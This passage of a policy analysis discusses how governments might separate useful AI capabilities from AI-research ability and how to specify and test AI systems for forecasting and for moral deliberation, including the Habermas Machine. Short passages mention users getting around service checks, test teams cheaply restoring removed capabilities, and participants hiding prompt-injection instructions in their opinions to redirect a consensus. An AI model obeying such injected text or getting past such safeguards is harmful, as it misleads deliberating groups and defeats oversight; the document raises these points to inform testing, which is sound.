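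A filtered model is the only one of these that a project could consider giving away. It would suit countries that don't want to depend on a foreign operator for advice. For models offered as a service, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of the missing knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. That could help a health ministry plan for a pandemic, but it is less useful for AI research, where the project would mainly need to withhold a skill rather than knowledge.

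Companies have shown some willingness to filter. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Alibaba have also released models with weaker offensive abilities, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Companies might make similar cuts to research ability if a permit depended on it, although they would lose far more revenue.

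A limited service allows the best performance, because the model behind it can be as capable as the law permits. The operator can check requests and withdraw access, but users regularly find ways around such checks. Restricting the form of the answers would help more. A service that accepts a forecasting question and returns a probability with a short explanation is much harder to misuse for AI research than one that writes and runs code.

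The operator's staff would still have the full model, so this design separates the abilities only for outsiders. If the model exceeds the legal limit, the operator must be the international project. Even then, the protection is temporary. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that leading open models perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Competitors may also train their own models on the service's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable.

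The scaffold is the quickest design to build because it needs no permit and no large training run. Its loss of performance may be modest. If spending follows Abecassis and colleagues' cost projections, and chips and algorithms improve at the earlier rates, the effective compute of leading models grows about tenfold a year, or roughly threefold in six months. If a scaffold improves forecasting as much as six months of progress does, a scaffolded model trained with a third of the threshold compute would forecast about as well as a plain model trained at the threshold.

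A compute threshold doesn't remove capabilities from the models below it. Most of Anthropic's recent models are well below the draft treaty's threshold, and Claude already leads some of the company's research. Anyone with the underlying model could replace a forecasting scaffold with one for AI research. Building a forecasting scaffold on a model below the threshold is therefore safe only if the model is weak at research or if governments also limit the compute that companies use for research agents.

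Governments should start with scaffolds on existing models, which add little danger because the models are already in use. For more powerful systems, a limited service is better until someone shows that AI research capabilities can be removed effectively. The project should publish weights only for models that have withstood a serious attempt to restore the capabilities its developers removed.

### Signs that separation has failed

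An inspectorate should decide in advance which results would count as failure, because developers will be reluctant to abandon an expensive model. Five observations would be particularly informative:

- **The filtered model keeps most of the ability.** Inspectors can compare it with an unfiltered twin and an older model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the share of the improvement that survived was (81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3), or 83%. A permit might require less than 25%.
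- **The helpful ability disappears too.** If models trained without code forecast no better than much smaller ones, the helpful capability depends on general skills that also support AI research.
- **A test team restores the ability cheaply.** The team might get 1% of the original training compute, which is roughly 18 times the share that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, and access to public papers and tools. If it brings the model close to its unfiltered twin, third parties probably could as well.
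- **Research ability rises during permitted training.** Hacking ability rose in this way at Moonshot as the company scaled up its general training. Inspectors should therefore run research tests throughout the training of a forecasting or negotiation model, even if its data contains nothing about AI.
- **Specialised systems lose their lead.** If general models catch up with the best forecasting scaffolds as soon as they come out, targeted work is no longer making the helpful capability arrive earlier.

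The first, third and fourth results would be reasons to refuse to let the weights be published and to offer the model only as a service, or to stop the run if it crossed the legal limit. The second would mean that a large forecasting model with a permit is also a step towards automated AI research, and inspectors would have to judge its permit on that basis. The last would undermine the case for subsidising scaffolds, but not for paying for outcome data or training officials.

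## Specifying and testing AI for forecasting

A government could commission a forecasting scaffold on an existing model today. It would first have to decide which questions the system should answer and how to judge the answers.

### What a government should ask for

Officials facing fast AI progress need to know when AI will gain particular abilities, how likely particular harms are, and what companies and other governments will do. Above all, they need to know how a policy would change them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen argues that decision-makers also need to understand why an event is likely, what would make it less likely, and how their alternatives compare.

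Someone also has to choose the questions, and popular ones are often uninformative. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find near-term questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, then judged how informative each question was. The experts' questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The panel was small, but the difference is large enough that a government should pay experts to write its questions before paying for forecasts.

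A first specification could look like this. The numbers are suggestions.

| Requirement | What the system must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Question types | Give probabilities for yes-or-no events, ranges for quantities, and a separate forecast for each policy option | Score each type separately |
| Time horizon | Forecast one month, six months and two years ahead, and further ahead on request | Publish accuracy at each horizon, and label any horizon that has no results yet |
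| Calibration | Be right about how often it is right: events it puts at 20% should happen about 20% of the time | Group the forecasts by probability, with at least 100 resolved questions in each group |
| Stated reasons | Name the main evidence and the assumption that matters most | Have experts check the sources, then change the assumption and see whether the forecast moves sensibly |

With 100 questions in the 20% group, chance alone would typically shift the observed share by about four percentage points, so smaller groups would reveal little about calibration. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

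### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system answers four questions:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
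|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.125. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability of an event is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. It varies between questions, so scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

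Squared-error scores are poor at separating good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a system that puts it at 0.1% will have an expected score only 0.00008 worse than one that correctly says 1%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 independent questions, yet a government might prepare for a 1% risk and ignore a 0.1% one. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would cut the number of questions only by about half. Good results on everyday questions are therefore weak evidence that a system can judge the probability of a catastrophe.

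### How a current system works

Cassi AI makes one of the strongest systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines its method. For a question such as "Will the European Commission fine an AI company before July 2027?", the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether the Commission has opened an investigation and how long earlier cases took. It writes search queries for each.
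2. It retrieves up-to-date documents.
3. It discards those that are irrelevant or too old.
4. Several language models each make a forecast from the remaining material.
5. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

According to Hindustan Times, the British start-up Mantic gives its system specialised datasets from behind paywalls, while Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records so that its system can rely on the more accurate ones.

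Speed and price are already the clearest advantages of AI forecasters over human ones. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, with a list of reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. For $10,000, a ministry could ask the AI about 1,250 questions, enough to compare every serious option for a policy and repeat the comparison when circumstances change.

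### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast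 on market questions.

Two months later, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Its questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Governments therefore shouldn't assume that the most expensive supplier is the best.

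#### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, responded to the ForecastBench result with *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. They normally work in teams, which have outperformed individuals in randomised trials, and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Comparing those 2024 forecasts with the forecasts of AI systems from two years later requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

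The institute had acknowledged the problem with the adjustment and promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. It had published no results from that round by early December.

Metaculus, which runs the Cup, published newer results on 1 December. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters who answered the same live questions. The professionals were ahead by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked participants individually, professionals still took the top four places.

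This answers much of Good Judgment's objection, because the people were a team and the comparison was current. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the people and bots were equally good. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval for that season from a human lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4 points.

#### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

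In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench by simply copying the market price. ForecastBench's Brier Index rescales the Brier score so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

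That correction may be too strict for the two leaders, because others had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. Tested individually, both beat the price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The superforecasters also saw prices, so the objection applies equally to people and machines.

Trading results also suggest that some systems can find mistakes in market prices. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But successful traders are much more likely than unsuccessful ones to publicise their results, and software can profit by finding many small errors quickly without having better judgement about any one of them.

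Few questions about AI policy have an active market, so a ministry needs to know how well models forecast with and without a market price. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading entries, typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. A government should therefore hide market prices from the models it tests.

#### Political judgement

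The average also hides weaknesses on some of the subjects governments care about most. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) questioned models about the Middle East war at 11 points during its first days, using only the news available at each point. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politics with many actors. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert forecasters found that agents failed mainly in judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would do what they had announced. Both judgments are central to predicting whether a rival government will keep to an AI treaty.

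Parity also falls well short of the narrow superintelligence MacAskill hopes for. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance dominates such events and people are already close to the limit of accuracy. The results so far are consistent with that prediction, but AI has been improving quickly enough that another year or two of tests should settle it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI will make good forecasts cheap and plentiful but not much more accurate.

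### Conditional and causal forecasts

A minister considering a law wants to know what the law would do. Almost every test described so far asks only what will happen.

A conditional forecast comes closer, since it gives the probability of one event if another occurs. But FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how misleading it can be. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without an American pause on frontier training before the end of 2026. The model gave 62% with a pause and 8% without one. The estimate was higher with a pause because the model assumed that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, and that a world with such a shock would be dangerous anyway. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause the damage.

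A made-up example shows how much the two kinds of forecast can differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious AI incident this year. The chance that legislators pass a pause is 50% after an incident and 1% otherwise. Without a pause, the chance of a later disaster is 80% after an incident and 5% otherwise. A pause halves the chance of disaster in either case.

| Chance of a disaster | With a pause | Without a pause |
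|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 34% | 9% |
| Causal forecast | 6% | 13% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, yet they make a policy that halves the risk look nearly four times as dangerous as doing nothing. The causal forecast avoids this by fixing the chance of an incident at 10% whether or not there is a pause:

P(disaster | do(pause)) = Σ P(disaster | pause, *z*) × P(*z*)

"Do" means someone imposes the pause, and *z* is the background situation, here an incident or no incident. A conditional forecast would weight the situations by how likely they are given that a pause has passed.

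AI makes this calculation practical because it can produce a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background factors. The result is causal only if these factors include every important one that affects both the policy and the outcome.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are preparing a new test.

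#### Experiments in Freeciv

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments with the strategy game Freeciv. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the models a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's cities, money, technology and wars. The models forecast later turns, and the researchers then continue the game to score the forecasts.

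Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts in two pilots with altered saved games, in which they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change slightly improved the average score of all nine models in both pilots. A placebo test, which used conditional wording although nothing had changed, hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's score, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations and note that the computer opponents follow fixed rules, unlike real adversaries.

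#### Choosing a system for policy work

The system that tops an ordinary leaderboard may be the wrong one for policy questions. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested statistical time-series models on shop sales. When shops set prices in response to demand, more data improved the sales forecasts but not the estimates of what a price change would do. Choosing a model by forecast accuracy alone could even favour those that were worst at estimating the effect of prices. Like these models, language models can predict well from a correlation without capturing what causes what.

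FutureSearch sells a partial solution. Its system forecasts the outcome of each option as if advising the person who will decide. The company thinks this works when one person will decide soon, supplies the relevant background and can't easily reverse the decision. Research grants usually meet these conditions and a decision on a training permit might, but major legislation usually doesn't. FutureSearch admits that it hasn't solved its own example of the pause.

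Governments could create better tests themselves. Whenever a ministry runs a randomised trial of a policy, it could ask several AI systems to predict the effect before anyone sees the results. Over a few years this would produce a track record for causal forecasts about real policies, which barely exists now.

### Long-range forecasts

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, while the consequences of an AI treaty could take decades to appear. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past predictions offer little guidance because many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with.

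In Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The models also badly underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. Each was asked for a treasury level that a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below. In a related analysis of one model that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of the outcomes at the longest horizons fell below that level. The nine models included GPT-5.1 and are no longer the best, but a government shouldn't assume that newer ones have solved the problem.

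Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as asking an AI with no knowledge of recent events to predict them. Until someone does that well, governments can break a distant question into shorter-term ones. For example, they can score the assumptions that a forecast about AI in 2045 makes about 2027 and 2028 long before they can score the forecast itself.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, the subject on which MacAskill most wants advance notice. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September, OpenAI published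 a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of them.

There have been other surprises. One alone would prove little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* describes a follow-up to an earlier tournament in which superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%, to the scores that AI reached on four benchmarks by 2025.

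This record is worse if the four results were independent. In that case, if each had a 9.7% chance, all four would happen about once in 11,000 cases. If they were different signs of the same general progress, the chance could be nearly one in ten. Some researchers therefore regard the record as a single large miss. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past doesn't suit a field where progress follows rapid growth in compute.

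Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for specific benchmarks with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. They seem to be better at extending a trend on a known test by a few months than at predicting when AI will achieve something new.

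Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much. The institute's researchers told Alexander that the system just raises all its AI estimates without working out the implications. A better approach is to keep a separate record of its forecasts on AI questions and adjust new forecasts for past errors. Suppose a government has agreed to activate an emergency plan when the risk reaches 20%, and AI developments that its system put at 10% have happened a quarter of the time. It should activate the plan at a forecast of 10%. With only a handful of past cases, the adjustment will be rough, so officials should also watch direct measurements, such as how much AI speeds up research inside companies.

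### How forecasting can go wrong in use

#### Leaked answers

Developers like to test their systems on past events because they don't have to wait for the results. But a model's training data may include the outcome, or a search may return an article written afterwards. Li and colleagues cite evidence that instructing a model to ignore information about the outcome is unreliable, so they chose a war that began after the models' training data ended. A government can use past events to compare versions of a system by giving each version the same documents from the time. But it should base purchases on forecasts that the supplier submits before the event and can't change.

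#### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast can prevent what it predicts. Suppose a cyberattack would have an 80% chance of success if nobody expected it, and defenders reduce that chance by 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point in the published forecast. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 50%, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50%, even though publishing it reduced the attack's chance of success from 80% to 50%.

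Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If a government publishes a high probability that a rival will break a treaty, the rival may expect retaliation and break it first. Training a system only to score well does not teach it to favour the forecast that leads to the better outcome. Agencies should ask what will happen both if they take no new action and under each response, and think carefully before publishing forecasts about a rival's intentions.

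#### Reliance on one model

If many agencies use systems built on the same general model, the agencies may all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of the average forecast's error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecast. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 28%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 82%, so the other nine forecasts add very little. The close agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen about colds is reassuring only if the two systems use different sources and models.

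There is also a conflict of interest when a system built on an AI company's model forecasts whether that company's next product will be dangerous. For such questions, a government should use models from at least two competing developers, and human forecasters who submit their answers before seeing the models' forecasts.

#### Military and market advantage

A forecast is worth more to its owner when others don't have it. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, and worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A state that believed it alone could predict how its rivals would respond to an attack might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

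The questions themselves can be sensitive. If a ministry asks a commercial service how markets would react to chip export controls next Tuesday, anyone who sees the query can guess what the ministry is planning and trade on it. Sensitive questions should stay on computers the government controls, and officials and contractors with access should not be allowed to trade on the answers or bet on related events. But forecasts about shared dangers, such as an accident with an AI system, should be published by default, because rivals who see the same warning have a common reason to act.

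## Specifying and testing AI for ethical deliberation

Rapid AI progress could raise new moral questions, and MacAskill gives the example of what people owe to an AI system that might be sentient. No event will settle that question in the way that events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Governments may have to make laws about such systems while experts still disagree about both the facts and the ethics.

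### Three different jobs

"AI for ethical deliberation" can mean three quite different products.

| Job | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a person reason | A minister asks for the best arguments for and against letting companies delete AI systems that may be sentient | The minister understands the question better and can defend a decision |
| Finding statements a divided group can accept | A citizens' panel looks for a rule on deletion | People on each side accept the text, and it still says something |
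| Answering moral questions outright | An official asks whether deleting such a system is wrong | The answer is correct, if moral questions have correct answers |

MacAskill's Forethought note covers roughly the first two jobs. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's Forethought paper adds AI that tackles hard philosophical questions directly. They hope such AI would help humanity avoid catastrophic moral errors that are easy to overlook. They also worry that superintelligent systems with poor philosophical foundations could go badly wrong.

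A good assistant for the minister would separate facts from values. Research can partly answer whether an AI system's reports of pain correspond to anything inside it, but how much a 5% chance of pain should count is a moral question. Facts can still make the moral question easier. Suppose a retired model's weights take up 5 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. Keeping them would cost $1,200 a year, so a government ban on deleting retired models of that size would cost companies almost nothing. The minister would still have to decide whether storing a system that never runs does it any good.

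Governments should buy and test AI systems for forecasting, ethical deliberation and negotiation separately, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. For example, a system that finds wording everyone accepts has no particular tendency to find the right answer.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system for groups is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to one another directly. A round takes about 15 minutes:

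1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants see the leading candidates and rank them for real.
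5. Participants write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose five people are considering three statements about AI systems that might be sentient:

- A: companies may delete them until somebody proves that they are sentient.
- B: companies may stop running them but must keep the weights.
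- C: companies must keep them running.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | C | B | A |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Eva | B | A | C |

Only Eva puts B first, but B beats A three to two (Chloe, Dev and Eva prefer B) and beats C three to two (Ana, Ben and Eva prefer B). The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks the statement that beats every other one, if there is one. If the contests go in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. It also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote.

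A wrong prediction can change the outcome. If the reward model wrongly ranked A above B for Eva, A would win by three to two, although Chloe and Dev like it least. Participants rank the final candidates themselves, but they see only those that did well in the predicted vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It suggests showing participants the predictions and letting them make corrections. Any government buying such a system should require both.

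A different voting rule would also protect minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adapts the proportional veto, under which *k* out of *n* people who agree can block ⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1 of *m* statements, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose Eva really does prefer A. Two people out of five can block ⌈6/5⌉ − 1 = 1 statement, so Chloe and Dev block A. The other three can also block one statement, and they block C, which leaves B. For a question as divisive as digital minds, this rule is probably better than letting three people outvote two.

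### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

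Group members also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general. AI's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

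The critiques increased the weight of minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Most participants came from an online research platform, but 200 were a representative sample who took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. They discussed nine issues, including Brexit and the minimum wage, without the expert testimony such assemblies normally hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and relies on them already knowing the subject. This is tolerable for Brexit, but many people have never thought about digital minds. A panel on digital minds would have to hear from researchers who disagree with each other before anyone wrote an opinion.

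### Criticisms and successors

Some critics reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself never wanted discussion organised around reaching agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. Producing such statements is a good use of the system, provided it is instructed to record disagreements as well as common ground.

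Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, raises a harder problem. Participants' approval can't show whether they took in one another's reasons or whether the machine just found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner suggests the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after the discussion, members rate a set of arguments and rank the possible policies. For every pair of members, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are (*c*) and how similar their rankings are (*p*), both as correlations:

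DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |*c* − *p*|

If the correlation between two people's ratings of the arguments is 0.6 but the correlation between their policy rankings is only 0.2, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If discussion raises the second correlation to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people with a correlation of −0.5 on both would score a perfect 1, because they disagree about policy as much as about the arguments. The index therefore doesn't favour consensus.

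Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons as well, but their starting views were only about a third as diverse. Even with detailed instructions, the study's deliberation index rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, while the index fell on ethically contested questions, such as a policy on begging in Uppsala. The models dated from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but digital minds are clearly among the difficult topics.

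These results count against replacing citizens with AI agents, but they are little evidence about an AI mediator working with real people. Some successors move towards replacement. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives take part on behalf of users who lack the time. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that left-wing and right-wing voters always back their own candidate's proposals. Such predictions are useful when people already have opinions on familiar policies, but on digital minds a representative would often have to invent an opinion for somebody who hasn't formed one.

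*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no clear improvement in the Habermas method's results as the number of candidate statements rose from 1 to 50. However, its experiments used automated scoring and a small general model, Gemma 2 9B, instead of the model that Tessler and colleagues had trained on people's ratings. Buyers should therefore ask for evidence about the exact system on offer. Participants can also hide instructions to the model in their opinions, which is called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero studied how such attacks can amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus, so tests should include participants who attempt them.

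Tessler and colleagues tested the method only on small groups, so nobody knows how well it works for large populations. In their 2026 paper, they acknowledge that seeking approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results ten at a time. Participants could check the statement at every level.

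### How well language models reason about morality

Models do well when somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave 12 published moral dilemmas to six models and to members of the public, and kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers on five skills, such as weighing considerations and noticing missing information. Every model's answers did at least as well as the human answers on every skill, and GPT-4o's did better on four of the five.

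In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts in these scenarios. A minister's file on digital minds would look more like these scenarios, with one important fact about how a company trained its model somewhere in 300 pages of technical documents.

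*MoReBench* (2025) is a larger test, with 1,000 dilemmas. For these, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, and an AI judge checks which ones a model's reasoning meets. Models' success in mathematics, coding and science didn't predict their success on this test. In 30 cases, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sides got nearly the same average score (0.53 and 0.55), so the test doesn't reward one side of a moral dispute.

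Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write criteria themselves, as the experts had done. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models contained 84–89% of what the experts had included, while their ordinary answers scored 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

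This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations that matter, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. A long list can include every important point without showing which is decisive, and AI models did the rewriting. The revised test also barely separates strong models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, so a government couldn't use the test to choose between suppliers.

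Results in philosophy more broadly are also mixed. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) finds that newer and larger models are usually better at judging arguments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models repeatedly propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and revise the definitions in response. An AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did, and further rounds made the definitions longer but no more accurate. If legislators wanted to define sentience, AI could supply many objections to a proposed definition, but people would have to reject the bad ones.

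### Testing without agreed answers

A model may give a good moral answer because its training data contained a similar one. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper, and distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving answers based on the relevant reasons). Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that current AI lacks moral competence but future systems might have it. The distinction matters to a buyer because a system that merely repeats familiar answers is likely to fail on new questions, such as those about digital minds.

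Each of the available tests would miss something important:

| Test | How to apply it to digital minds | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ask the same question in different words and formats | A system that is always wrong in the same way |
| Acceptance by opposed sides | Ask supporters and opponents of legal protection to approve one text | Empty wording, and harm to anyone outside the group |
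| Endorsement after reflection | Ask people again a month later, once they have heard the best objections | Manipulation with lasting effects |
| Expert grading | Have philosophers grade the arguments without knowing who wrote them | Blind spots that the experts share |
| Deliberative Reason Index | Compare members' reasons and policy choices before and after discussion | False beliefs that the whole group shares |

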